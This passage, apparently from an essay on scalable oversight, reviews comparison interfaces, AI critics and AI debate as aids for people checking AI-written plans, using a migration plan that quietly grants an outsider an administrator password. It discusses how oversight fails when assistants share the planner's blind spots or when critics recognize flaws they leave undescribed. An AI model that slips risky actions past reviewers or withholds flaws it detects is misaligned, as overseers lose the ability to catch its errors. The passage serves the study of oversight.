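In the studies of these two systems, researchers didn't plant a dangerous statement and check whether people caught it. Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) came closest to high-stakes work with the interviews in *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*. They showed AbstractExplorer and two other prototypes to 22 legal professionals and asked whether, when and for which documents they would use them. Lawyers have good reason to compare texts closely, because replacing "shall" with "will" can change what a contract requires. But people's opinions of a tool can't establish whether it would help them catch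 such a change.

A newer system shows how far people's opinions of a tool can differ from their performance with it. In *Open Response Explorer*, Gu, Chen and Glassman (2026) had 12 people read a set of short arguments and write their own. The set began with ten arguments written by GPT-5, so participants were partly comparing AI outputs. The system divides each argument into labeled parts and colors phrases that play the same role.

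| Average score | Plain list | Open Response Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand (1 to 7) | 4.75 | 3.83 |
| Help in telling strong arguments from weak (1 to 7) | 2.50 | 5.08 |
| Quality of the participant's own argument, graded by an expert (1 to 5) | 3.33 | 3.25 |

People found the work easier and felt better able to judge the arguments, but their writing was no better. Nobody checked whether they had in fact become better at telling strong arguments from weak ones.

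One participant could use the colors to spot a faulty argument at a glance, because "a complete thesis needs to contain all colors". Colors might also help reviewers notice a missing safeguard. If a display of migration plans gave testing the backup its own color, the lack of that color in Plan A would stand out next to Plan D, which tests its backup. Plans A and B both lack the test, so the color would appear nowhere, and a reviewer comparing them would have to know to look for it.

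### Noticing that the AI made a choice

Speed is only one reason to use such displays. Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024), in *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, argue that people can't reject a choice an AI system has made for them unless they notice it, and can't judge it well without enough context. Most design advice, such as making a bad suggestion easy to undo, helps only people who have already noticed the problem.

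Seeing alternatives helps people notice that a choice was made. Glassman once searched for the recommended daily dose of folate in pregnancy, and Google displayed two answers, one ten times the other. She opened both sources because of the gap and learned that the higher dose was for pregnancies at higher risk of a particular birth defect. The alignable difference between the doses exposed an assumption that was unstated in both answers.

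In another search, Glassman looked up how the chance of having twins changes with age. Two automatic answers gave the same surprisingly high rates for women over 35. Both had taken the rates from one web page, where they described women who had used fertility treatment, and both left out the page's even higher rate for younger women. Because the answers agreed, nothing on the results page suggested a problem. Two AI-written plans that both leave the backup untested would give a reviewer the same false reassurance.

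In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman apply the argument to judges who consult chatbots. One American judge had asked several chatbots whether an in-ground trampoline counts as landscaping under an insurance policy. A chat window shows one answer at a time, which hides how much the model's answers vary, so the paper recommends displays that show several together. For the database migration, that might mean asking for five plans instead of two. More plans would improve the odds that at least one includes a test of the backup, unless the model always omits that step.

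Glassman and colleagues recognize this limit. They cite a study in which people comparing two prototypes of a design commented on the differences and neglected what the prototypes had in common.

### What happens to a sentence that matches nothing?

An aligned display could make reviewers even more likely to overlook risks that have no match in the other plan. If it showed only the groups that contain sentences from both plans, the password would disappear. If it faded whatever most answers don't mention, the password would be faint, and a reviewer would reasonably conclude that it didn't matter.

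Glassman and colleagues describe a reading tool that avoids the first mistake. It prints the less important words of a document in lighter shades of gray but keeps them all legible. Earlier versions let readers hide the lightest words, which defeated the purpose because readers couldn't object to losing words they couldn't see.

Positional Diction Clustering also keeps everything, and it has two displays. In the colored grid, the password sentence would be the only one without a color, which a reviewer could read as either "unusual" or "unimportant". In the line-by-line list, it would stand alone with every word dark. The list seems safer for a risk that only one plan has, but it is worse for a shared flaw. If both plans delete the old database as soon as the copying ends, most of the second sentence saying so turns gray.

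A separate list of unmatched items would remove the ambiguity. The reviewer would find only the password under the heading "Only in Plan A". Gero and colleagues included a roughly similar feature, which highlighted the five most distinctive words in each answer. It was the least popular feature in the comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That isn't strong evidence against the idea, because a distinctive word can be trivial and a list of whole sentences would be easier to understand.

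A more serious objection is that the list could be too long. Two ten-page plans in different styles might have a hundred unmatched sentences, most of them harmless or just reworded. The program could put sentences about access, deletion and spending at the top, but someone would have to choose those categories, and a danger nobody anticipated would end up near the bottom. Reviewers could also read a sentence in the list and still give it too little weight, as Jeong and colleagues found AI judges did. They may need someone to explain what the password would let an outsider do.

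### Critics and debaters

A second AI system can provide that explanation and also raise problems that no comparison would reveal. For example, a critic that reads only Plan A can point out that nobody tests the backup.

Early experiments found that AI critics help people notice errors. In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to describe flaws in summaries. People who saw these critiques found about 50% more flaws than people working alone, and the critiques helped even with summaries that people had written to mislead. But the models could recognize some flaws that they failed to describe, so the lack of a critique didn't mean the model had detected no flaws.

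McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did the same for code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid programmers to insert subtle bugs into AI-written programs and describe them, which gave the critic known errors to learn from. The critic caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and passed on fewer false alarms, so they helped mostly by filtering. Both studies used models that are now obsolete, and current critics should find more.

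A critic that sees both plans could go further and write, "Plan A gives an outside company permanent access, and Plan B gives it none". This gives the reviewer two values to compare, as an entry of "none" in a table does. Structural alignment predicts that this sentence would make the reviewer more likely to notice the password than a warning about Plan A alone would. No known experiment has compared the two kinds of critique. The closest evidence is the approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues, which tested stating an action's consequence in words, but the result of that test was inconclusive.

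*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a form of debate in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and reply to each other's claims, and a person picks the winner. The debater for Plan B would bring up the password. The debater for Plan A might answer that the monitoring tool needs access, and the first could reply that it needs access for only a day. The reviewer could then compare the access the password gives with a shorter period of access, which neither plan contains.

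The results with human judges depend on the format. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave people a short argument for each of two answers to hard questions about a text, and the arguments didn't make them more accurate. Later experiments allowed several rounds. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges hadn't read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used AI debaters instead in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. The 2023 comparison is the better guide to what an opponent adds, because judges in both groups heard from someone who had read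 the story.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, found that debate also improved people's judgments of disputed Covid-19 claims more than a single AI adviser did. Those questions each had one right answer, whereas two plans can both be bad. If the debaters argue only about which plan is better, neither gains by mentioning the untested backup that both plans share. If they argued about whether to accept Plan A at all, the one opposing it would have a reason to mention the backup.

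### When the assistant misses it too

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Bridgers et al., 2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate overall at checking the facts in AI outputs. But people relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at judging when to trust it if it displayed only search results and evidence. An assistant reviewing Plan A might therefore help more by showing the line that grants an administrator password, and what that password opens, than by labeling the plan unsafe.

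They also found that an AI system and people did better together than either did alone when the AI's confidence determined whose rating was used. This works only when the AI is unsure about the cases it gets wrong. Glassman and colleagues warn that AI systems can be confidently wrong, and that a second AI checking the first adds its own errors, which the user must also catch. If a checker were wrongly certain that Plan A was safe, a person might never see the plan.

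The worst case is an assistant that misses the same things as the system that wrote the plan. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favor models similar to themselves. A model that leaves a backup test out of its own plan may well fail to flag a missing one in another model's plan.

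Suppose a reviewer working alone misses 60% of serious risks, and that this rises to 90% if having an assistant makes the reviewer relax. An assistant with different weaknesses misses 20% of the risks in a plan, and one that shares the planner's blind spots misses 70%. If the reviewer accepts every correct warning, and the two otherwise miss risks independently, these are the shares that get past both:

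| | Reviewer stays alert | Reviewer relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant with different weaknesses | 12% | 18% |
| Assistant with the planner's blind spots | 42% | 63% |

These numbers are invented. In three of the four cases, including those where only one problem occurs, the reviewer does much better with the assistant's help. When both problems occur together, slightly more risks get through than without the assistant.

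Companies can work on the two problems separately. Reviewers could write down their own objections before seeing the assistant's, which would make it harder to relax. A critic from a different developer might miss different problems than the planner does, although the findings of Goel and colleagues suggest that this protection is weakening. For some risks, a company can also run a direct test instead of relying on a reader's judgment. For example, restoring the backup on a spare machine would reveal whether it was broken, even if the planner, the critic and the reviewer had all missed the problem.
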